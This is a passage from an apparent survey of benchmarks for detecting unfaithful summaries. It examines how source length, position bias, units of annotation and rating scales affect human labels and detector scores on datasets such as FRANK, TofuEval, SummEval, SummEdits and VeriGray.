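A person can reread a 400-word article for every claim, and most detectors can process it whole. In a long source, the evidence for one claim may be spread over distant passages. The TofuEval summary with the wrong total for job cuts at three carmakers is an example. A detector needs all three figures to check the total, and if it processes the source in pieces, the figures may never appear in the same piece.

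Many detectors do have to work in pieces because they accept only short inputs. They compare a summary sentence s with each piece of the source, d₁ to dₙ, and then combine the results. The usual rule takes the best match:

support(s) = max [M(d₁, s), …, M(dₙ, s)]

Here M is the detector's score for one piece. The rule accepts a sentence if at least one piece supports it. Taking the minimum instead would require every piece to support it, which makes little sense if each piece covers a different part of the story.

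Wan and colleagues compared these rules on their eight datasets, using GPT-4o as the detector. Three of the datasets had no natural divisions, so the choice of rule made no difference there. No method did well on the other five. Balanced accuracy averaged 52.2% with the minimum, 55.5% with the mean, 61.0% with the maximum, and 62.1% when GPT-4o read the whole source at once. Splitting the source therefore lowered balanced accuracy by about one point with the best rule and ten with the worst.

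Scores also depended on where the sources were split. MiniCheck, a smaller detector, averaged 59.6% over all eight datasets when it split the sources into fixed-length pieces, and 63.3% when it split them at the boundaries between documents or sections. SummEval and DialSummEval can hardly reveal such differences because their texts are under 600 words, and a detector rarely has to split texts that short.

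*Fast and Faithful* (2026) also argues that existing benchmarks do not require reasoning over long contexts. Its alternative benchmark uses documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Half of the LLM responses about these documents contain inserted errors.

### Neglect of the middle

Language models have often made worse use of information in the middle of a long input than at its beginning or end. To test whether this affects faithfulness, Wan and colleagues collected LLM summaries of texts from six datasets and used MiniCheck to match each summary sentence with the document or section that best supported it. On four of the datasets, sentences about the middle of the source tended to be less faithful than those about the beginning or end.

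This evidence is weaker than it looks because no person labeled these summaries, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was only 63.3%, and an invented sentence doesn't really correspond to any part of the source.

The researchers also moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end before GPT-4o summarized them. On a set of short scientific texts, faithfulness scores were 67.6% (beginning), 62.1% (middle) and 68.2% (end), lowest for the middle, as the theory predicts. But on two sets of longer scientific articles, the middle scored highest, by less than two points. The effect was largest on sources made up of 100 documents with about 88,000 words in total. The scores there were 62.7%, 66.5% and 84.6%, which reflects higher faithfulness at the end more than lower faithfulness in the middle.

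Position can also affect detectors. When Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a detector with the documents reordered in the same way, its balanced accuracy on one news dataset changed by up to 7.8 points, although the original order there was random. That dataset has only 90 summaries, so part of the change may be noise. Averaged over five datasets, the scores were 63.3% (beginning), 61.7% (middle) and 63.1% (end), so the score for the middle was only fairly slightly lower.

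Newer models seem to have less of this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied its position. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 points between the best and worst positions, compared with 6.8 for a small Qwen3 model. Accuracy varied even less for models that reason at length before answering. However, finding one answer is easier than summarizing a whole text faithfully. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested summaries of several news articles and found that input order had little effect, but it measured political fairness and word overlap instead of faithfulness.

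### Detectors on long summaries

Zhong and Litman compared 11 detectors on four collections of long documents, including LongEval's machine summaries. They scored the detectors against yes-or-no labels, where one error makes a summary unfaithful, and against the share of faithful sentences or clauses in each summary.

On LongEval, the ranking of detectors depends on whether they are scored by correlation with the shares or by balanced accuracy. A version of MiniCheck had the highest correlation (0.94) but a balanced accuracy of only 68.7%. InFusE had the lowest correlation (0.72) but tied for the highest balanced accuracy, at 84.7%.

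The likely reason is that almost every summary in LongEval contains an error. The published scores fit a split of 5 fully faithful and 75 unfaithful summaries. If this is the split, misclassifying one faithful summary lowers balanced accuracy by ten points. Zhong and Litman recommend the graded scores for long summaries, unless most sentences in a dataset are unfaithful.

The detectors' main weakness on UniSumEval's long texts was false alarms. The three detectors that Zhong and Litman examined closely each flagged between 904 and 1,179 sentences, although annotators found only 392 unfaithful ones. More than 75% of the flagged sentences were faithful according to the human labels. Some of these may contain real errors that annotators overlooked in a long source, but most are probably false alarms.

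### Novels

*LongNovel* (2026) tests detectors on much longer sources, taken from Chinese novels and English book chapters. Its test set has 600 summaries of texts at four lengths, from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and half of the summaries at each length are unfaithful. These are the balanced accuracies (%) of five models:

| Detector | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
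| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |

*LongNovel* concludes that performance falls as the source grows. It did fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-8B, but DeepSeek-V4 Flash improved slightly. The drop for GPT-5.2 at 100,000 tokens could be chance, since there are only 100 summaries at that length and the 95% confidence interval is 65% to 82%.

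The design also can't isolate the effect of source length, because the target length of the summaries rises from 900 to 1,500 words as the sources get longer. Detectors given a longer source therefore had more summary text to check as well. Many of the errors were also inserted by LLMs, and these may be easier to find than natural ones.

The same study tested splitting each summary into short segments, matching each segment with a passage of the novel, and accepting the summary only if every segment passed. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 81.0% to 83.0% but lowered the older DeepSeek-V3's from 68.0% to 51.0%, about the level of guessing. The study suggests that a weaker detector's mistakes quickly add up because splitting requires many more decisions.

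## The unit of annotation: whole summary, sentence, clause or span

How much a benchmark records about an error depends on the unit of annotation, the piece of a summary that receives one human judgment. Take a three-sentence summary of the vaccine text from the first section:

- The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014.
- Clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started.
- Scientists think that it is unlikely to be ready this year.

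If the only error in a three-sentence summary is the year "2014" in the first sentence, an annotator who judges the whole summary can call it unfaithful but can't show where the error is. An annotator who judges each sentence can mark the first as unfaithful, which also gives an error rate of one sentence in three. An annotator who marks spans would mark "2014".

| Unit | Datasets | What it makes measurable |
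|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | SummEval, DialSummEval, SummEdits | A verdict or rating for each summary |
| Sentence | FRANK, TofuEval | The sentence with the error, the share of unfaithful sentences, and the error types in each |
| Clause | LongEval | The share of unfaithful clauses, and a narrower location |
| Span or word | Some of the sets in AggreFact | The exact wording, and the share of words that are wrong |

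SummEdits labels each summary as a whole, but comparing an edited summary with its verified original shows where the edit is.

SummaC and AggreFact keep one label per summary, but the datasets they pool used several units. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) sorts AggreFact's sets by unit: whole summaries for SummEval and FactCC, sentences for FRANK and Wang'20, spans for Polytope, XSumFaith and Goyal'21, and single words for CLIFF. Zhang and colleagues instead describe FactCC as labels for single sentences paired with an article. Anyone who wants to locate an error within a summary needs the original datasets.

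### Sentences and error types in FRANK

Pagnoni and colleagues first tried rating whole summaries on a Likert scale. Annotators agreed less, and the ratings did not show where the errors were, so the final version of FRANK uses sentences. The annotation worked as follows:

1. Crowd workers completed a tutorial and had to score above 85% on a qualification test.
2. Three workers judged each sentence, which they saw in the context of the whole summary.
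3. Each worker decided whether the sentence was factual.
4. If it was not, the worker chose one or more error types.
5. A sentence counted as wrong if most of the workers found an error in it.

The researchers also tested the workers during the task on sentences with artificial errors. The workers judged 4,942 sentences in total. The 1,000 XSum summaries have one sentence each, so the 1,250 CNN/DM summaries average about 3.2 sentences.

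FRANK's seven error types, listed earlier, belong to three levels, depending on whether the error lies within a statement, lies between statements, or makes the statement impossible to check:

| Level | Error type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a statement | Predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. |
| Within a statement | Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Within a statement | Circumstance | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
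| Between statements | Reference | "They say", when the summary has mentioned nobody |
| Between statements | Link | Scientists ran human trials and then sequenced the virus's DNA. (The source has the opposite order.) |
| Impossible to check | Outside information | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Impossible to check | Grammar | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

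Workers could also choose "other", but this made up only about 1% of errors.

FRANK's one-sentence XSum summaries have no errors between statements. They can't contain a pronoun that refers back to an earlier sentence, but they could contain a wrong link, since the example in the table fits into a single sentence. In practice, though, a benchmark of one-sentence summaries can't test a detector on either type of error.

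The error types are less certain than the verdicts on whether a sentence is factual. Fleiss' kappa was 0.39 for the types and 0.58 for the verdicts, even though the figure for types covers only sentences that all three workers had rejected. The types still help to find a detector's weak spots because, as Tang and colleagues explain for TofuEval, they can be used to calculate what share of each type of error the detector catches. They can't be used to calculate how often it is right when it flags a given type, because detectors usually don't name the type.

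### Sentences in TofuEval

TofuEval's annotators also judged each sentence with the whole summary available, and wrote a short explanation for each sentence they found unfaithful. Linguists among the paper's authors then assigned the error types, mostly from these explanations. Unlike FRANK, TofuEval leaves out errors that span more than one sentence, because the task was already complex. Every sentence in a summary could therefore be judged faithful even if the sentences are misleading together.

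Published counts of TofuEval's sentences differ because Tang and colleagues later expanded the benchmark. The original paper reports 3,966 sentences. The later release added annotations for a sixth summarizer, bringing the totals to about 1,800 summaries and 5,000 sentences. Zhang and colleagues count 4,903 sentences in this larger version, and the subsets in *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the detector of that name, add up to 4,905. The two-sentence difference is too small to matter, but results on the original and larger versions are not strictly comparable.

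A sentence can still contain many claims. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to split TofuEval's sentences into simple claims and got an average of 4.7 per sentence. Annotators had accepted one sentence that gives the wrong number for a city council resolution but is otherwise correct. Even when a sentence is correctly labeled as unfaithful, the label doesn't show which of its claims are wrong.

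### Whole summaries and clauses in LongEval

LongEval splits the sentences in its long summaries at conjunctions and punctuation, often into clauses, because Krishna and colleagues found the sentences "overloaded with information". Lee and colleagues call the resulting pieces key facts, which is a little misleading. In summarization research, key facts are usually the points a good summary should include, but LongEval's pieces cover everything in the summary, important or not. Lee and colleagues also describe TofuEval's unit as "mixed" because it rates other qualities, such as relevance, for whole summaries, but its faithfulness labels are all for sentences.

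To compare the two approaches, Krishna and colleagues had the same 120 summaries judged as wholes and by clause, with three annotators each time. In the clause version, annotators gave each clause a yes or no, and the share of yes answers became the summary's score. The table shows the average standard deviation between annotators after converting all scores to a 100-point scale:

| Summaries | Rated as a whole | Judged by clause |
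|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The smaller spread reduced the average uncertainty in the correlation between automatic measures and human scores from 0.35 to 0.15 on the biomedical summaries.

Both methods also ranked the summarizers in the same order on each dataset. Human-written summaries came first on both, followed by BART-DPR and BART for the stories, and by LongT5 and BigBird-PEGASUS for the biomedical articles with copying blocked. This agreement is reassuring but not strong evidence, since two random rankings of three items match one time in six.

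The unit of annotation may account for only part of the improvement, because the experiment also changed other parts of the procedure. The whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier study, whose annotators had helped create the SQuALITY dataset and used a scale from 1 to 100. For the biomedical articles, new annotators rated whole summaries from 0 to 5. The clause annotators were different people, who gave yes-or-no answers and were shown highlighted source passages to help them.

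Averaging alone also reduces the spread. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, and one annotator rejects the first four while another rejects the next four. Both score it 80%, so the spread is zero, although they disagree about eight clauses. Agreement on individual clauses is a better check. All three annotators gave the same answer for 82% of the story clauses and 74% of the biomedical ones, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.74 and 0.53. The improvement is thus probably real, especially for the stories, but the spread of the scores overstates the agreement.

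### Spans

None of the six newly annotated datasets has human labels for the exact words that are wrong. Span labels would show how much of a summary is wrong, which can vary a lot among unfaithful summaries. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark unsupported spans in about 112,000 summaries by four small language models. In the unfaithful summaries of SAMSum chats, the marked spans made up 42.6% of the text for Llama 3.2 1B and 22.9% for the larger Llama 3.1 8B. For CNN/DM, the figures were 14.1% and 8.0%.

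People did not check these marks at scale, and GPT-4o marked far more spans than people did in the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the comparison shows that a yes-or-no label omits how much of a summary is wrong. The same "unfaithful" label can apply to a CNN/DM summary with one wrong name and a chat summary that is mostly wrong.

Some errors have no obvious span. Zhang and colleagues describe a sentence that presents certain drug concentrations as generally applicable, when the source gives them for only two laboratory systems. Because the error is a missing condition, one annotator might mark the concentrations, another might mark the whole sentence, and a third might mark nothing.

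### The costs of smaller units

Judging smaller units requires more decisions but not necessarily proportionally more time, because annotators have to read the source either way. Krishna and colleagues allowed 35 minutes for rating three biomedical summaries as wholes (about 12 minutes each), and 15 of those minutes were for reading the article.

The time for clause-level annotation can only be estimated. Krishna and colleagues write that a typical 24-word XSum sentence has two or three units. At that rate, a 190-word biomedical summary would have roughly 16 to 24, which would take 11 to 16 minutes at the median of 41 seconds per unit from their highlighting experiment. The true time is probably higher, because the first few units take much longer than the median. The clause annotators earned about $15 to $16.50 an hour and the whole-summary annotators $20, so the total cost may have been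 similar.

TofuEval's sentence labels took longer, at an average of 36 minutes for each set of five summaries, or almost three minutes per sentence. This included reading the transcript, writing explanations and rating relevance. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which also collected sentence labels, reports that finding the relevant evidence in the source takes the most time. If so, splitting a sentence into clauses adds little work when one passage supports the whole sentence, but much more when annotators must search for evidence for each clause separately.

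Another drawback is that LongEval weights every clause equally, so a wrong drug dose in a medical summary lowers the score as much as a wrong minor detail. Krishna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important clauses, but note that importance differs between fields and readers. TofuEval likewise treats all errors as equally severe. Ratings of whole summaries let annotators consider severity, though each annotator may do so differently.

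Small units can also lose their context. A clause such as "he refused" means little unless the reader knows who "he" is, so FRANK, LongEval and TofuEval showed annotators the rest of the summary. Automatic splitting also creates fragments. Zhang and colleagues examined a sentence splitter's output on samples from three summarization benchmarks and found that 2% to 11% of the pieces were unclear or contained no checkable claim.

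For detectors, losing context seems to matter less than one might expect. *MiniCheck* tested splitting claims into simpler facts on ten datasets, four of them from AggreFact and TofuEval. The average balanced accuracy of eight detectors changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. It separately tested rewriting claims so that they made sense on their own, and no detector improved on average. Perhaps the source usually makes clear who or what a claim is about.

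LLM detectors in TofuEval generally did better when asked to judge each sentence separately. On main-topic summaries of council meetings, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 56.6% when it judged whole summaries and 74.7% when Tang and colleagues combined its verdicts on single sentences. They write that whole-summary judgments were worse for all models, but on summaries of marginal interview topics, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 71.2% on whole summaries and 65.8% by sentence.

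The advantage doesn't seem to come from hiding the rest of the summary. *MiniCheck* gave a newer version of GPT-4 the whole summary and asked it to label every sentence, and the model did about as well as when it saw one sentence at a time. Labeling all the sentences at once also cut the cost of running the TofuEval test set from $16.70 to $6.72.

### Minimum and mean

To get one result per summary, researchers have to combine the labels of its units. If F is 1 for a faithful unit and 0 for an unfaithful one, the two usual methods are:

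minimum = min(F₁, …, Fₙ)

mean = (F₁ + … + Fₙ) / n

Taking the minimum of the sentence labels applies the strict rule that one unsupported statement makes the whole summary unfaithful. The vaccine summary at the start of this section has labels of 0, 1 and 1, so its minimum is 0 and its mean is 0.67. If the second sentence were also unsupported, the mean would fall to 0.33, but the minimum would still be 0.

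The mean distinguishes between degrees of error, but it depends on how the text is divided. If the summarizer had joined the last two sentences with "but", the labels would be 0 and 1, and the mean would fall from 0.67 to 0.5 even though the content was the same. Splitting the first sentence into two claims, that the FDA approved the vaccine and that this happened in 2014, would instead raise the mean to 0.75. The minimum is 0 in every case. Percentages based on sentences are therefore not directly comparable with percentages based on clauses.

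TofuEval labels a summary with the minimum of its parts' labels, and LongEval uses the mean. FRANK's sentence labels can be combined either way. Its figures of 43% and 92% for summaries with errors follow the strict rule, under which one wrong sentence makes the whole summary wrong. *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model* (2023) instead averages FRANK's majority sentence labels to get a graded score. *FineSurE* (2024) uses the same sentence labels to test detectors at three levels, with balanced accuracy for sentences, correlation for summaries and rank correlation for summarizers. Benchmarks with only a whole-summary label don't offer this choice, and Zhang and colleagues find signs that their annotators did not always apply the strict rule.

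### Why longer summaries fail the strict rule more often

Under the strict rule, every additional sentence is another chance to fail. If each of n sentences has the same probability p of being unfaithful, and errors occur independently, the probability that the summary is unfaithful is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

TofuEval (Tang et al.) reports error rates for both sentences and summaries, so its data can be used to test this formula. The table applies the formula to main-topic summaries, using the overall average of 2.7 sentences per summary. All error rates are percentages.

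| Summarizer | Interviews: unfaithful sentences | Summaries, predicted | Summaries, observed | Meetings: unfaithful sentences | Summaries, predicted | Summaries, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.8 | 22 | 22.2 | 4.4 | 11 | 10.9 |
| WizardLM-30B | 14.6 | 35 | 35.9 | 13.7 | 33 | 31.5 |
| WizardLM-13B | 17.4 | 40 | 35.9 | 15.8 | 37 | 41.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 19.6 | 45 | 42.7 | 17.6 | 41 | 33.0 |
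| WizardLM-7B | 29.1 | 60 | 49.6 | 21.3 | 48 | 35.6 |

The predictions are close for GPT-3.5-Turbo and WizardLM-30B but much too high for WizardLM-7B. One likely reason is that WizardLM-7B's interview summaries are short, averaging 44 words compared with about 62 across all models and both types of conversation. If its sentences are about as long as the other models', it writes about 1.9 sentences per summary, and the formula then predicts about 48%, close to the observed 49.6%.

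Errors may also cluster, because a model that misunderstands a transcript can get several sentences of one summary wrong. The same number of errors then affects fewer summaries. This could explain why WizardLM-13B's observed figure on interviews, 35.9%, is below the prediction. Length doesn't explain the gap, since its interview summaries are longer than average, at 70 words, and correcting for this raises the prediction to about 44%.

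The choice of unit can change which summarizer looks better. When summarizing council meetings, WizardLM-13B had a lower share of unfaithful sentences than Vicuna-7B and WizardLM-7B, but the highest share of unfaithful summaries of all five models. Its summaries were also the longest, averaging 73 words.

The effect is much larger for long summaries. At the 7% sentence error rate that Zhong and Litman counted in UniSumEval's long texts, the formula implies that 20% of three-sentence summaries are unfaithful, compared with 52% of ten-sentence summaries and 77% of twenty-sentence summaries. Two benchmarks can therefore report very different shares of unfaithful summaries even when the models have the same error rate per sentence.

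## The rating scale: five points, percentage, yes or no, and borderline

Researchers choose the rating scale separately from the unit of annotation. For example, annotators judged whole summaries in both SummEval and SummEdits, but they scored each one from 1 to 5 in SummEval and decided whether it was faithful in SummEdits.

The same error can lead to different ratings on each scale. In the vaccine summary from the previous section, one of the three sentences gives the wrong year. The summary is unfaithful on a yes-or-no scale and 67% faithful on a percentage scale. On a five-point scale, one annotator might give it a 4 because most of it is right, and another might give it a 2 because the year is important.

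| Scale | Datasets | What annotators chose | Usual score for detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | SummEval, DialSummEval | 1 to 5 for each summary | Correlation |
| Percentage | LongEval, FRANK | Yes or no for each clause or sentence, averaged later | Correlation |
| Yes or no | TofuEval, SummaC, AggreFact | Yes or no for each sentence (TofuEval), mixed (SummaC and AggreFact) | Balanced accuracy |
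| Yes or no, without borderline cases | SummEdits | Consistent, inconsistent or borderline | Balanced accuracy |

The percentages that Lee and colleagues list for FRANK and LongEval are averages of yes-or-no answers, so the possible scores depend on the number of units. With majority labels, a three-sentence CNN/DM summary in FRANK can score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, while a one-sentence XSum summary can only score 0% or 100%.

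### Correlation, balanced accuracy and AUC

Correlation is suited to graded scores, and balanced accuracy is suited to yes-or-no labels. Pearson's correlation treats every step on a five-point scale as equally large, which is doubtful for faithfulness. The step from 5 to 4 may separate a flawless summary from one with an error, while the step from 2 to 1 separates two bad summaries. Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau avoid this problem because they use only the order of the scores.

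Balanced accuracy requires a cut-off if the detector produces graded scores. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 automatic measures on 11 datasets, instead uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a cut-off. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random faithful text a higher score than a random unfaithful one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%. Using the detector to block unfaithful summaries still requires choosing a cut-off.

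### SummEval: five crowd workers and three experts

For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues had five crowd workers and three experts rate every summary on coherence (whether the sentences form an organized whole), consistency (whether the source supports the facts), fluency (the quality of each sentence) and relevance (whether the summary includes the important content). Annotators saw the article with a group of summaries in random order, and each group included the human-written summary as a common point of comparison. The instructions explain the four qualities but do not define the individual scores, so annotators had to decide for themselves what separates a 3 from a 4.

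The experts had all written about summarization, two for academic conferences and one in a senior thesis. After the first round, they reviewed cases in which two scores were more than two points apart. If two experts were within a point of each other, only the third rechecked their score. Otherwise, all three did. The experts' Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd workers' alpha was 0.49, so before the review the experts had agreed less than the crowd workers.

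The experts could see one another's scores during the review, so the 0.71 does not measure independent agreement. The review also did not cover smaller disagreements, so if two experts gave a summary a 5 and the third gave it a 3, nobody had to check whether the third had found a real error. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) describes a later dataset of product opinion summaries with a stricter rule. Its three raters discussed every gap of two or more points until they were at most one point apart, and their agreement on faithfulness rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

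One SummEval article is about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. One summary of it contains the false statement that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary an average of 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.4. Another summary was factually correct but repeated the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, but the crowd workers gave it only 3.2 for consistency, lower than their score for the summary with the false statement. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers' overall impression of a summary influenced all four of their ratings.

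Most of the experts' consistency ratings are 5, the top of the scale. According to *TRUE*, all three experts gave a 5 to 81.6% of the summaries. (The 91% mentioned earlier for SummaC's version comes from a different rule for converting the ratings.) Twelve of the 17 systems averaged between 4.82 and 4.99, while the two worst averaged 3.40 and 3.27. Each system has about 300 expert ratings, so one expert giving one summary a 2 instead of a 5 lowers the system's average by 0.01, which is the difference between BART (4.94) and T5 (4.93).

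These small differences affect tests of automatic measures. Fabbri and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which gives every pair of systems the same weight. Those twelve systems form 66 of the 136 pairs, so almost half of the pairs differ by less than 0.2 points.

The skew also affects tests on single summaries. *ReFeR* (2024) reports that smaller LLMs such as Gemma-2-9B can get higher correlations than larger ones because, like the experts, they give almost everything a high score. This can only be part of the explanation, since a model that gave every summary the same score would have no correlation. The smaller models must also have given lower scores to some of the summaries that the experts scored lower.

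Researchers still use the experts' ratings as the correct answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), for example, uses them to test LLM judges on 700 of the summaries.

### DialSummEval: three students and a rule for removing scores

Gao and Wan also began with crowd workers. Five workers rated each of DialSummEval's 1,400 summaries, and they finished within a day. The average consistency scores of the 14 systems ranged only from 3.21 to 3.40. An early Transformer model scored 3.25 and the human-written summaries scored 3.30. Gao and Wan considered this unrealistic and discarded the ratings.

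They then recruited three college students. Candidates first rated the summaries of ten chats and continued only if the researchers were satisfied with their work. Each student rated all 1,400 summaries over about ten days. Their scores varied much more between systems, averaging 1.57 for the Transformer and 4.37 for the human-written summaries.

Before calculating these averages, Gao and Wan removed scores they considered noise. If two students gave the same score and the third gave a different one, they dropped the third score. This removed 840 of the 4,200 consistency scores, which means the students split two to one on 60% of the summaries. The published alpha of 0.67 is for the remaining scores. The only disagreements left are on summaries that all three students scored differently, so agreement on the original ratings was almost certainly lower.

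The rule can also hide errors. If two students miss an error and give a 5, while the third notices it and gives a 2, the summary gets a perfect 5 instead of a 4.

As with SummEval's crowd workers, the four ratings may not be independent. The systems' average scores for consistency and relevance had a correlation of 0.99. Better systems may be better at both, but an automatic measure that ranks the systems well for consistency could be measuring relevance instead.

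### How detectors treat summaries in the middle of the scale

Laban and colleagues used DialSummEval's ratings to examine how detectors treat summaries that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. They grouped the summaries by average consistency score and calculated the percentage of each group that a detector accepted as faithful. These are the results for five of the 13 detectors:

| Average rating | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | QAFactEval | PaLM2-Bison | Claude 1.3 |
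|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 25.3 | 1.1 |
| 2.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 35.3 | 9.8 |
| 2.5 | 6.6 | 29.7 | 17.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| 3.0 | 24.6 | 45.9 | 24.6 | 78.7 | 13.1 |
| 3.5 | 45.9 | 73.6 | 44.5 | 93.6 | 33.6 |
| 4.0 | 54.2 | 76.4 | 54.7 | 97.2 | 37.3 |
| 4.5 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 70.3 | 98.4 | 47.1 |
| 5.0 | 87.9 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 45.8 |

GPT-4 agreed with the students at both ends of the scale, accepting 2.2% of the summaries near 1.5 and 87.9% of those near 5. Its verdicts were mixed in between, where it accepted 24.6% of the summaries near 3 and 54.2% of those near 4. Only four of the 13 detectors were right at least 80% of the time in both the lowest and the highest group, so Laban and colleagues are too generous when they write that most detectors do well at the ends. They also write that most are divided between 2 and 4.

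The mixed verdicts in the middle of the scale may be due to ambiguous ratings rather than detector errors. An average of 3 can mean that all three students saw a moderately serious error, or that one gave a 1, one a 3 and one a 5. A 4 is also ambiguous. Under the strict rule, a detector should reject a summary with even one small error, so GPT-4 may have missed small errors in the summaries near 4 that it accepted. Or the students may have taken off a point for something that was not an error. The ratings come without reasons, so we can't tell which.

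### The case for yes-or-no labels

Because of this uncertainty, Laban and colleagues recommend yes-or-no labels. "Unfaithful" then means that an annotator found at least one unsupported statement, which someone else can check against the source. A detector can likewise identify the unsupported statement behind its label.

Explanations matter because a detector can give the right answer for the wrong reason. In a test with inserted errors, GPT-3.5-Turbo was usually more accurate than Claude 1.3 but gave about half as many correct explanations.

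Yes-or-no labels also suit the common use of filtering out unfaithful texts, and *TRUE* adds that they make it easier to combine datasets from different tasks.

The evidence that annotators agree more on yes-or-no labels is weaker, because none of the following comparisons shows the effect of the scale alone. Pagnoni and colleagues found lower agreement with Likert ratings in their pilot study, but they compared ratings of whole summaries with labels for single sentences. Krishna and colleagues also changed the unit and the scale together. SummEdits has much higher agreement than DialSummEval, but its annotators judged small edits to summaries that they had already checked.

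### The case for degrees

Pagnoni and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no label for a summary leaves out too much, because some errors matter more than others and the number of errors affects how factual a text seems. They instead average the sentence labels, which reflects the number of errors but not their seriousness. A five-point rating can reflect both, though it doesn't show how much each contributed.

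Ratings also preserve differences among bad summaries. In DialSummEval, the Transformer averaged 1.57 out of 5 and the pointer-generator network 2.10. With averages this low, at least 86% of the Transformer's summaries and 72% of the pointer-generator's must have scored below 5. A yes-or-no label that required a perfect score would put all of these summaries in the same class.

The number of errors also affects how hard a yes-or-no benchmark is. In SummEdits, the detectors averaged 59.2% balanced accuracy when unfaithful summaries contained one type of error and 74.1% when they contained four. Two benchmarks with the same share of unfaithful summaries can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

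*TRUE* defends yes-or-no labels partly because text generators were still at an early stage in 2022. Machine translation researchers proposed finer annotation only after years of progress had made coarse labels insufficient. By the same reasoning, finer scales become more useful as summarizers improve.

### Borderline cases in SummEdits

SummEdits annotators could label an edited summary "consistent", "inconsistent" or "borderline". They could choose "borderline" if the edit made the summary unclear or if the verdict depended on a subjective interpretation, and Laban and colleagues encouraged them to do so whenever they were unsure. The researchers then removed the borderline summaries, about 6% of the total, so the released data has only the other two labels.

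At least 20% of the summaries in each domain had more than one annotator. For these, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.82 with all three labels and 0.92 after removing the summaries that any annotator had called borderline. Some increase was expected, because removing them also removes every disagreement involving that label. The 0.92 may also be too high for the summaries with only one annotator, because those kept may include some that a second annotator would have called borderline.

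Removing 6% of the cases probably had little effect on the scores. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, which would have been about two points lower if it had guessed on the missing cases. More importantly, without those cases SummEdits can't test whether a detector recognizes a case with no clear answer.

### VeriGray and claims that need outside knowledge

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* presents VeriGray, a benchmark of 2,044 sentences from 412 LLM summaries that keeps borderline cases. One of its source texts reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and received his sixth in 1986. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would accept this, knowing that Masters winners receive a green jacket, but other readers would have to look it up.

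VeriGray's annotators labeled sentences like this one "out-dependent". If D is the source, E is knowledge from outside it and s is the sentence, the definition is:

D ⊭ s and E ∪ D ⊨ s

A sentence gets this label when the source alone does not imply it, but the source and outside knowledge together do. Annotators searched the web and had to cite a reliable page for each such sentence. They labelled a sentence "ambiguous" if it had several readings that would receive different labels. For example, one summary states that a factory moved because of "pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

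| Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | 13% |
| Out-dependent | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Under 1% |
| Fabricated | 12% |
| Contradicting | About 3% |

The middle categories especially affect GPT-5's error rate. 6% of its sentences were clearly unfaithful, and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Counting both groups as errors would give an error rate of 22%, while discarding the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences would give about 7%.

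The definition of "out-dependent" is broad. In the golf example, outside knowledge only helps to interpret the source, but the definition also covers true statements unrelated to the source. The earlier sentence about China's vaccine trials would be out-dependent if true and fabricated if made up. Annotators therefore have to check whether a statement is true, which the usual definition of faithfulness was meant to avoid. The label is still more precise than "questionable", which the earlier benchmark FaithBench uses for cases where the answer may depend on whom one asks.

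*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* evaluates detectors in two ways, one of which leaves out the middle categories and uses balanced accuracy. GPT-5 scored 82.5% in that evaluation, or 83.6% with access to the web pages the annotators had collected.

The second keeps the middle categories and orders the labels from contradicting to explicitly supported, with fabricated, ambiguous, out-dependent and implicitly supported in between. For every pair of sentences with different labels, a detector is penalized 1 if it reverses their order and ½ if it gives both the same verdict. The ranking loss is the average penalty. Guessing gives a loss of 50%, and GPT-5 with the web pages had 31.9%.

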